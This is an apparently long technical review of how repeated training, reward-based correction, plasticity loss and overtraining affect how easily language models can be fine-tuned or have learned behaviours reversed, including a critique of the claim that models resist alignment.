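Olmo's accuracy more than doubled, then stopped improving once the model had nearly memorised its examples. Qwen's accuracy peaked at eight epochs and then fell. More epochs also meant fewer examples, so the fall may be due to a lack of variety as much as to repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for one pass over all 51,200 examples, so the comparison did not disadvantage the single-epoch runs.

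These results conflict with the findings on pretraining less than they first appear to. As the number of epochs increased, Olmo's loss on worked solutions outside its training data rose considerably, as it does in pretraining with too many repeats, but its accuracy still improved. A good solution can differ from the one in the test data, so a model can solve more problems while giving a lower probability to that wording.

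Some of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%, and an unfinished answer can't be marked correct. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out reasoning abilities the model acquired in pretraining, but they don't claim to have found the cause.

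Repeating the data did not cause extra forgetting in this experiment. Olmo's scores on a broad knowledge test fell less when it trained repeatedly on 200 examples than when it trained for the same number of steps on new examples.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter model. With 640 steps of 32 examples each, eight passes over 2,500 examples worked better than one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000 worked even better, though this used batches eight times as large. More examples therefore still help if there is enough compute to repeat them.

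### Do diffusion models gain more from repeats?

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Because the hidden tokens change on every pass, the model gets a new problem each time it sees the same text.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. Using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, they estimated the constant k at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones. Repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to about 100 epochs in the diffusion models, but for only about four in the autoregressive models.

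At first, diffusion models learn much more slowly than autoregressive models. With 100 million tokens and the model size recommended for a single pass, the diffusion models' loss was 10.65 after one epoch, compared with 7.07 for the autoregressive models. The best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50.

The advantage of diffusion models seems to come largely from predicting tokens in many different orders. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on the usual order plus 15 random ones, and after 100 epochs its loss came close to that of the diffusion models. Hiding some of the input tokens while keeping the usual order did not help.

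It is less clear that diffusion would be better for a large model. The compute at which it overtakes autoregressive training grows as the amount of unique text to the power 2.17, so with ten times as much text, diffusion needs about 150 times as much compute to overtake it. The datasets in these experiments were tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train current models. The autoregressive models might also have done better with stronger protection against overfitting. Chai and Xiong cite work in which heavy weight decay and combining several models allowed further gains from a fixed dataset.

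## How fast can a well-learned response be reversed?

In the toy model with two responses and one logit, we can calculate exactly how repetition affects later correction. Suppose training has reinforced response A, and a developer now wants response B. A has logit z and probability p, so B has probability 1 − p. After 1,000 units of training, where a unit is one step at a learning rate of 1, z is about 6.9 and the model gives B about once in a thousand attempts. How long it takes to return to even odds depends mostly on whether the new training supplies B or relies on the model to produce it.

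### Demonstrations and rewards

Supervised training on B has the loss −ln(1 − p), whose gradient is p. The logit therefore follows

dz/dt = −rp

where r is the learning rate. Since 1/p = 1 + e^(−z), integrating down to z = 0 with r = 1 gives

supervised time = z + 1 − e^(−z)

For z = 6.9 this is 7.9 units of training. The gradient is close to its maximum when the model is confidently wrong, so the logit falls by almost 1 per unit.

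In reinforcement learning, suppose B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0. The expected reward is 1 − p, and following its gradient gives

dz/dt = −rp(1 − p)

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of sampled responses according to their rewards, follow this equation on average. The extra factor, 1 − p, is the chance of sampling B. Penalising A instead would not help. The model produces A constantly, but each sample moves the logit by only 1 − p, so the average change is the same. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), the time to even odds is

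reward time = 2z + e^z − e^(−z)

This comes to 1,008 units. The original training followed z + e^z = 1 + T, where T is the length of that training, so the reward time is exactly T plus the supervised time. In this model, reversing a response through reward alone therefore always takes slightly longer than learning it did.

| Original training | Logit of A | Chance of B | Supervised time | Reward time | Reward time with normalisation |
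|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.57 | 1.0% | 5.6 | 106 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.10% | 7.9 | 1,008 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.010% | 10.2 | 10,010 | 200 |

Ten times as much original training adds only about 2.3 units to the supervised time, but multiplies the reward time by almost ten. (The last column is for a variant that rescales the rewards.)

If even odds are not enough, making A as rare as B had become takes another 1,000 units of supervised training, or 1,008 with rewards. Supervised training quickly stops a learned response from dominating, but making that response very rare takes about as long as learning it did.

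### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the probability of success is p, the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. *SPPO* (2026) derives the resulting weight on a success, which is about 32 when p is 0.001.

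*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the size of the resulting gradient as exactly √(p(1 − p)), so the logit follows

dz/dt = −r√(p(1 − p))

and the time to even odds is 2(e^(z/2) − e^(−z/2)), or 63 units after 1,000 units of original training. This change affects the speed of training more than its aim. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO still maximises a quantity that rises with the probability of success.

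The figure of 63 assumes very large groups. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives the share of groups of N responses that produce any gradient:

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With groups of eight and B at 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups contain both responses. The others almost always contain only A, so every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. When B appears, it usually makes up one eighth of its group, so it seems far more common than it is and gets a weight of about 2.6 instead of 32. Averaging over all possible groups of eight gives a reversal time of about 385 units. Larger groups recover more of the gain but require more samples per step.

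Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies errors in the reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in the estimated gradient when rewards are noisy, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, but made little difference when they were sparse and reliable.

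*GDPO* (2026) reports a case in which removing the division did harm. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters used the correct format for tool calls 4.74% of the time before training, 76.33% after GRPO, and 0% after GRPO without the division. Training rewarded correct calls as well as correct format, so competition between the two rewards may explain the failure better than slow learning does.

### When a third response gets in the way

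When a model has three or more possible responses, rewards can strengthen a habit before they weaken it. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses this problem. Under an ordinary policy gradient, each response's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the model's average reward).

Suppose the habitual response earns 0.9, a better one earns 1 and a bad one earns 0.1, and their probabilities are 0.989, 0.001 and 0.01 respectively. The rare bad response pulls the average reward down to about 0.892, which is below the habit's reward, so the habit's logit rises about 70 times as fast as the better response's. With these rewards, the better response starts to gain on a dominant habit only when it is at least four times as likely as the bad one.

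In a simulation with the same rewards, Mei and Osband started with probabilities of 0.94 for the bad response, 0.05 for the middling one and 0.01 for the best. Training moved towards the middling response and took more than 7,000 steps to escape it. An earlier simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) spent about 8 million steps near an inferior response.

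Mei and Osband's remedy gives very little weight to rare responses with below-average rewards, so those responses no longer help maintain the habit. In the simulation, training with the remedy escaped the habit far sooner. But the remedy can't remove the delay in the two-response model, which has no third response to cause the trap. Their bound on the escape time still grows as the combined probability of all the alternatives shrinks.

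### What one logit leaves out

The toy model has no shared parameters, so a correction in it can't affect other prompts. Mei and Osband construct an example with shared parameters in which their method gets stuck because different situations favour different changes. Their method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary one in their experiment with a small image-classification network.

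Conflicting data can also limit a correction. If a share f of the new examples still demonstrates A, supervised training follows dz/dt = r(f − p) and settles at p = f. If f is 10%, the model would keep giving A 10% of the time, no matter how long it trained.

Weight decay could make reversal easier by limiting how confident the model becomes. Suppose it pulls the logit towards zero at a rate of 0.01z during the original training. The logit then stops rising at about 3.4, and reward alone can restore even odds in at most 36 units. Real weight decay acts on weights rather than directly on logits, so its effect on a particular response is harder to predict.

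To preserve the model's other abilities, some developers also add a penalty to training. The standard one is the KL penalty, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original model's. With a penalty of strength β and a reward of 1 for B, training can lower the logit by at most 1/β. At β = 0.2, a logit of 6.9 can fall only to 1.9, which leaves A with a probability of 87%. More training would not lower it further unless the developer weakened the penalty or increased the reward.

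### Vanishing gradients in language models

A more general version of the slow reward equation applies to real networks. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards to the power 2/3. If nearly all the model's responses earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is poor. Collecting more samples would give a more accurate estimate of the gradient but wouldn't make it larger, because the bound applies to the expected gradient.

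They also compare the two methods in a linear classifier that starts with the wrong answer. If σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, reinforcement learning takes time of at least order 1/σ², while supervised training takes at most order ln(1/σ). In the one-logit model, 1/σ² is roughly e^z, so these bounds match the exponential and linear terms in the two reversal times.

Razin and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned several equally likely labels for each input. They retrained the networks with only one correct label per input, which for some inputs was a label the network had not learned. They calculated the expected gradient from every possible label, so poor sampling could not explain a failure. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on the inputs with unlearned labels, while supervised training succeeded quickly on both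 groups of inputs. This is a fairly direct test of reversing a learned response, though the largest network was a small version of BERT, an early language model.

They also examined seven text-generation datasets using GPT-2 and T5-base, two older language models. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the pretrained model's rewards were low and nearly identical. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the correlation between how much a prompt's rewards varied before training and how much its reward later changed was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of answering the question, so its outputs rarely earned a high reward.

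Common adjustments did not solve the problem. On NarrativeQA, standard reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.101, and higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all gave lower rewards. Adam, the optimiser used in these runs, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute far less than the others.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. The model failed every attempt, so all rewards within each group were identical. *POPE* (2026) describes how this can reinforce itself in a mixed dataset, as the model becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve and stops learning from those it can't.

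### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning can make alternative responses rarer. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and when it is near zero, almost all the probability is on one token. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. Without measures to preserve it, entropy fell sharply early in training and continued towards zero.

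On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800 both figures had passed 93%. Performance and entropy followed the relationship

R = b − a e^H

R is the score, H is the entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. As H approaches zero, R approaches a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

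The explanation is again that a logit changes in proportion to probability times advantage. Training usually rewarded responses that were already likely, which concentrated the probabilities further. Rewarding a rare response spreads them out. This fits with reinforcement learning curves that level off, but Cui and colleagues caution that the formula isn't universal, because other work has found different patterns with other models and with responses that the model being trained didn't generate.

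Low entropy does not necessarily make a particular correction difficult. Suppose a model's entropy averages 0.05 per token. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 50, as much uncertainty as a choice between e^50 equally likely responses. Many of these might differ only in wording, so we can't tell from the average whether the wanted response is among them. Cui and colleagues didn't try to reverse the behaviour their models had learned. A direct test would measure how often a model produces the wanted alternative before and after reinforcement learning, then how long it takes to make that alternative dominant.

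Entropy may also fall unevenly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a model's entropy falls faster on prompts from the domain it is trained on than on prompts from other domains. It also links severe entropy collapse to miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

Cui and colleagues found that adding an entropy bonus was unreliable. A small bonus had little effect, while a large one made entropy rise out of control. An intermediate value kept entropy stable but didn't improve performance. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy but lowered scores.

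Limiting updates on a very small number of tokens worked better. Cui and colleagues selected tokens whose probability and advantage were both unusually high, then either left some of them out of the update or penalised large changes to them. The penalty raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 38.6 to 40.6. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* shows that existing limits on update size can also raise or lower entropy, depending on how developers set them. Researchers still disagree about whether performance can improve without entropy collapse.

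### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

A short period of supervised training on demonstrations can avoid most of the delay. In the one-logit model, starting from z = 6.9, reinforcement learning alone takes 1,008 units to reach even odds. If 2.3 units of demonstrations first raise B's probability from 0.1% to 1%, reinforcement learning then takes 108 units. If 4.8 units of demonstrations first raise it to 10%, reinforcement learning takes only 13.

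Razin and colleagues found a similar benefit in language models. Supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the final NarrativeQA training reward from 0.101 to 0.537. On some datasets, a supervised phase with 1% of the examples and 40% of the steps gave 96% of the reward obtained with the full phase. It also greatly reduced the number of prompts whose outputs received nearly identical rewards, which supports the vanishing-gradient explanation.

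According to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), supervised training on reference solutions adds ability but can reduce entropy, which makes later exploration harder. The paper's method instead starts the model's answer with part of a correct solution, so that the model has a reasonable chance of finishing it. The paper cites earlier work that puts the best success rate p for learning near 50%, which is also where p(1 − p) is largest. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) similarly starts answers with parts of earlier correct solutions, for problems that the original model is very unlikely to solve even once in 512 attempts.

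Other methods change the problem or prepare the model in advance. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) finds that GRPO brings little or no improvement on problems the model fails in all 64 attempts. *Cog-DRIFT* rewrites these problems in easier formats, and training on them also improves performance on the original versions. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) uses reference solutions to improve the model before reinforcement learning begins.

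Most of these newer methods address problems that a model cannot yet solve, which is different from replacing a habit. If a model confidently makes up answers, for example, a developer can easily write examples in which it admits that it doesn't know, but a difficult proof may be much harder to demonstrate. Even so, a model may be able to produce a response that never appears in ordinary sampling. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested a model on 98 mathematics problems that it had never solved in repeated attempts. When the prompt also included a simpler subproblem that required an ability used to solve the original problem, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%.

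## Does longer training make a network harder to change?

In the one-logit model, corrections differ only in speed, but a language model can be hard to correct in other ways. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to stop flattering its users. The model may take a long time to stop. It may stop quickly but start again after a little more training on something else. Or it may stop but become worse at writing code. Any of these could count as hard to change, but longer training may not affect them all in the same way.

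### Slow to learn something new

Much of the older evidence comes from image recognition. In 2017, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained networks on blurred images, switched to clear ones, and gave every network the same amount of further training. The longer the blur had lasted, the less accurate the network was at the end. The researchers compared this effect to critical periods in animals, when poor vision early in life does damage that clear vision later can't repair. But networks that started on upside-down images recovered. This may be because upside-down images, unlike blurred ones, still teach a network to use fine detail.

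In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams trained a network on half of a set of images and then on the whole set. It fitted the whole set as well as a network trained on all the images from the start, but did worse on new images. Shrinking the weights and adding noise before the second stage largely closed the gap.

In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues found a clearer failure to learn. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model's. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, meaning that a trained network becomes less able to learn something new. Dohare's group prevented most of the decline by regularly resetting a few units that contributed little.

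In 2021, Danny Hernandez and colleagues reported a related effect in language models, which they called ossification. Pretraining on ordinary text helped models learn computer code when there was little code to train on. But when there was plenty, small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained on code from the start.

The experiment in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) came closer than these to simply lengthening an ordinary pretraining run. The researchers trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, repeating the cycle. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded the copy. They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve, which is smaller when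 the loss falls sooner.

Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones initially improved. The 5-million-parameter model started getting worse after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The largest model's score improved by more than 1.5% before worsening.

Three of the smaller models also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, which is more like ordinary pretraining. They got worse too, even without switching languages, but only after very long training. The 27-million-parameter model did not do worse at learning Vietnamese than in its first test until it had trained on 475 billion tokens. That is about 17,600 tokens per parameter, compared with about 850 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

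From the runs that switched languages, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10^(−5) × P^0.83

P is the number of parameters, not counting the table that represents each token as a list of numbers, and T is the number of 5-billion-token stages. With the unrounded exponent, 0.8269, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by about 1.8. But the 7-billion-parameter model has 22 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and two of the measured models were noticeably off the line.

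Longer training makes new learning easier until the model reaches the point where it learns Vietnamese best. The decline that the formula describes begins there, so a model just past that point still learns better than it did much earlier in training.

Nobody has found a single cause for the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, which would leave less of the network available for learning. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and its share of inactive units didn't rise after the fifth cycle. Weights tended to grow during training, but the 106-million-parameter model's weights shrank for twelve cycles while its ability to learn got worse.

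Even a model that has lost some plasticity may be a better starting point than a new one. *FIRE* (2026) continued a language model's pretraining on new data, starting from its best checkpoint or from later ones. The later checkpoints led to a higher loss. Resetting all the parameters first was no better, because the model then had to relearn everything.

### Weight decay during pretraining

Training settings, as well as training length, can affect how hard a network is to change. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on the same tasks.

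At each step, the optimiser AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − rλ, where r is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. With r = 0.0003 and the usual λ of 0.1, this removes 0.003% of each weight. The contribution of any one update therefore shrinks to about 37% of its original size over 33,000 steps. With λ = 1, this takes only 3,300 steps, so the weights depend much more on recent training.

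The best λ was usually higher if the goal was a good model after fine-tuning than if it was a low pretraining loss:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

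In the longest runs, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706, a large difference that late in training. The model with the higher loss still did better after fine-tuning. So learning curves don't always show which of two models will adapt better, and may even suggest the wrong one.

Han and colleagues measured final performance on the new task, which also depends on what the model already knows, so the result doesn't quite show that the weights had become easier to change. They found that with stronger weight decay, a simple linear classifier could more easily identify a text's topic and sentiment from the model's internal activations. That might give fine-tuning a better starting point without making the model any more flexible. Most of the tasks also added a skill, so the results provide little evidence about removing a habit. The best λ was lower in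 the longer training run, and it may fall further in runs as long as those of current models.

### Does a model spring back?

A model might learn a correction quickly but not keep it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned language models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They offer a theorem and experiments in support.

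The theorem treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A standard coding method uses about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a model with a lower loss can store the same text in less space. Ji and colleagues consider one model that has to compress three datasets: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, which teach the model to behave as its developers want, and an even smaller set D₃ from later fine-tuning. Their relative sizes are

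k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives positive

Θ means that the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little new data should affect the compression of the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much as that of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring further, and the smaller dataset is the softer spring.

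There seems to be a mistake in the signs. For each possible response, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be its probabilities in the three datasets, scaled so that each averages 1 over all responses. The model's own probability, on the same scale, is the weighted average

m = (k x₁ + x₂ + l x₃) / (k + 1 + l)

and γᵢ is the average of xᵢ log m. Differentiating at l = 0 gives

k × dγ₁/dl + dγ₂/dl = average of (x₃ − m) = 0

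The right-hand side is zero because x₃ and m have the same average. The change in γ₂ is therefore k times as large as the change in γ₁, as stated in the theorem, but in the opposite direction. Since the theorem also assumes that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent and follow the same distribution, the new data make the pretraining data slightly harder to compress and the alignment data slightly easier. This is the reverse of what elasticity requires. It happens because a little unrelated text makes the model less specialised in the pretraining data.

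A more basic problem than the signs is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. Fine-tuning uses only the newest data, and the usual worry is that those data will have too much influence. The size of the pretraining set can affect fine-tuning only through what pretraining left in the parameters, and the theorem doesn't describe what that would be. Ji and colleagues name the assumption that the data follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution as the theory's main limitation, but the assumption of joint training seems at least as important.

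### Does a lower training loss show resistance?

Models could still be elastic even if the theorem is wrong. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned a model on each part in turn, and saved a copy after each. Each copy then answered a new set of prompts. The researchers trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, which they call forward alignment, and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers, which they call inverse alignment.

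For Llama 2 7B and Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, the training loss was 0.2018 going forward and 0.1589 going back. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, although in one comparison the difference was only 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721). Ji and colleagues conclude that going back is easier, and that pretrained models therefore resist alignment.

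The trouble is that the two losses come from different texts. The cross-entropy loss is the sum of two quantities:

loss = entropy of the answers + distance between the answers and the model

The distance is the KL divergence, which training can reduce, and the entropy is the irreducible loss, which depends only on the answers. Suppose the earlier copy's answers have an entropy of 0.14 per token, the later copy's have 0.18, and the distance is 0.02 in both directions. The losses would then be 0.16 and 0.20, close to the reported values, even though neither direction was harder.

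A fairer test would subtract each copy's loss on its own answers, or count the steps needed to reach the same behaviour in each direction. It should also include the original pretrained model. The experiment only compares copies that have already had some fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how easily a model returns to its pretraining.

### What the rebound tests show

Ji and colleagues' other main experiment measured behaviour directly. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers to users), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers). Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower.

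This is better evidence than the training losses. In the one-logit model, a response with more training would always stay ahead, because two models that follow the same equation can't overtake each other. If the scores cross, the earlier training must have changed something besides the strength of one response.

But that change may have a cause other than a pull towards pretraining. A model that has trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has learned a lot about how film reviews are written, which could help it learn to write unfavourable ones. A return to pretraining should also stop at the pretrained model's behaviour, so it wouldn't explain why models with more positive training became more negative than the others.

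Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters and found a stronger rebound in the larger ones. The rebound was also stronger in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model with public checkpoints from 0.1 trillion to 3 trillion training tokens. Both results fit elasticity, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that larger and better-trained models learn more from a few examples. The rebound also appeared when the negative examples came first and the positive ones second, as one would expect if these models simply learn quickly in either direction.

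Training on data unrelated to the behaviour would be a cleaner test, because the data wouldn't push the model back. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen for having either large or middling gradients. Models trained on the high-gradient examples ended up closer to their pretrained versions, with a KL divergence of 0.14 versus 0.18 for the Qwen model and 0.51 versus 0.68 for the Llama model.

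This is some evidence that the models move back towards their pretrained versions, but weak evidence that a special force causes it. Many of the high-gradient examples asked for short answers, while the aligned models usually gave long ones. Learning to give short answers might be enough to make a model resemble its pretrained version. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the aligned parameters towards the pretrained ones. In the last layer of the Llama model, the similarity was 0.104 for high-gradient examples and 0.102 for middling ones, and the middle layers of both models showed no difference.

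A model can also return to its old behaviour without returning to its old state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on positive film reviews, then trained them in the opposite direction until their scores returned to their starting values. In one set of runs, the average log-probability of the original reviews was −3.000 per token in the base model. After the reversal, it was −2.893 in a model that had 128 steps of positive training and −2.874 in one that had 1,024. The models with more positive training also relearned the behaviour faster. The paper concludes that these traces are compatible with elasticity, but that a pull towards pretraining can't explain them by itself.

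### Longer pretraining can make a model fragile

A developer may be able to change a behaviour and keep the change, but only by damaging something else. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make this damage worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

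Catastrophic overtraining depended on the task and the model. With longer pretraining, OLMo-1B kept scoring better after it was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, but it also lost more of its other abilities. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. That could mean larger models don't have this problem, or only that it starts later in them.

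The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from a single run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To separate the effect of longer training from that of a lower learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Each model's learning rate fell to zero by the end of its own run. They then added random noise to the parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens.

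If the loss near the trained parameters is shaped like a bowl, random changes with variance v in every direction raise it by about

½ × v × (sum of the curvatures)

The damage therefore grows as the bowl gets steeper. Halving the size of the change cuts the damage to a quarter, because v is the square of the typical change. In the following made-up example, the damage from a steeper bowl eventually outweighs the benefit of more pretraining.

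| Length of pretraining | Loss before the change | Damage | Loss after the change | Loss after a change half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 0.20 | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 2.76 | 0.40 | 3.16 | 2.86 |

With the larger change, the model is best after two units of pretraining. With the smaller one, it is still improving after eight.

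Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the small models on mathematics, code and other tasks instead of adding noise. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At high rates, the final loss fell and then rose as pretraining lengthened. Higher learning rates brought the turning point earlier, as larger changes do in the table.

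This is fragility, which is close to the opposite of rigidity. A rigid model would keep its old abilities and fail to learn the new behaviour, whereas the same update changes too much in a fragile model. If this is why late correction is hard, stronger updates will make the problem worse.

### Is training length the cause?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that fine-tuning also damaged several other models more when they had been pretrained for longer. But they attribute this mainly to the falling learning rate during pretraining rather than to the number of tokens.

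Their argument depends on how sharply curved a minimum training can settle into. If the learning rate is r and the curvature in some direction is h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − rh. When rh is greater than 2, the parameters overshoot by more each time and leave that region. Training therefore tends to keep the curvature below about 2/r, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth allows the curvature to become ten times as large.

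Two of the models Rofin and colleagues studied, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a lower one at the end. The researchers estimated steepness by adding noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. Steepness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens were the only cause, the damage should have increased throughout the constant phase.

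They don't claim to have proved this, because most of their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models also complicate the explanation, because the learning rate fell to zero in all of them, but those with longer pretraining were still more fragile. This may be because a longer run spends more steps at each low learning rate, which gives the curvature more time to grow.

If the learning rate is the main cause, developers could make models less fragile without shortening pretraining. Rofin and colleagues cite Watts and colleagues, who studied shortening the phase in which the rate falls, and Yano and colleagues, who studied omitting it. Either change may leave the base model with a higher loss, because lowering the rate removes noise from the parameters at the end of a run.

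The learning rate during fine-tuning also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different rates and compared them when they had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Those trained at higher rates had lost more of their other abilities. A lower rate can therefore fit the fine-tuning data just as well and do less damage. But Springer and colleagues point out that keeping the changes small enough to protect old abilities can also stop a model from learning the new task.

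### Rigid or fragile?

Researchers disagree about which kind of difficulty the OLMo-1B result represents. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count it as loss of plasticity and note that it fits their formula. They predict that a 1-billion-parameter model will start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and OLMo-1B got worse after somewhat more than 2 trillion. Rofin and colleagues describe such models as more plastic, because the models learn new features and lose old ones more readily.

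The results after fine-tuning don't settle this. OLMo-1B's lower score on following instructions could mean that it had become slower to learn, or that fine-tuning had damaged abilities it needed to follow instructions well. In Springer and colleagues' small models, longer pretraining sometimes led to a higher loss even on the fine-tuning task, but only at high learning rates. That looks more like damage, since a model that was slow to learn should have benefited from a higher rate.

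Measuring how far a model moves is more informative. In Rofin and colleagues' experiments, the same fine-tuning changed the internal activations of later checkpoints more than those of earlier ones. In a different test, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, slightly changed the weights of one of two identical networks, then trained both on the same data in the same order. Pretrained pairs were far less likely than newly initialised pairs to reach different solutions. But in some language models, more pretraining made the two copies more likely to diverge.

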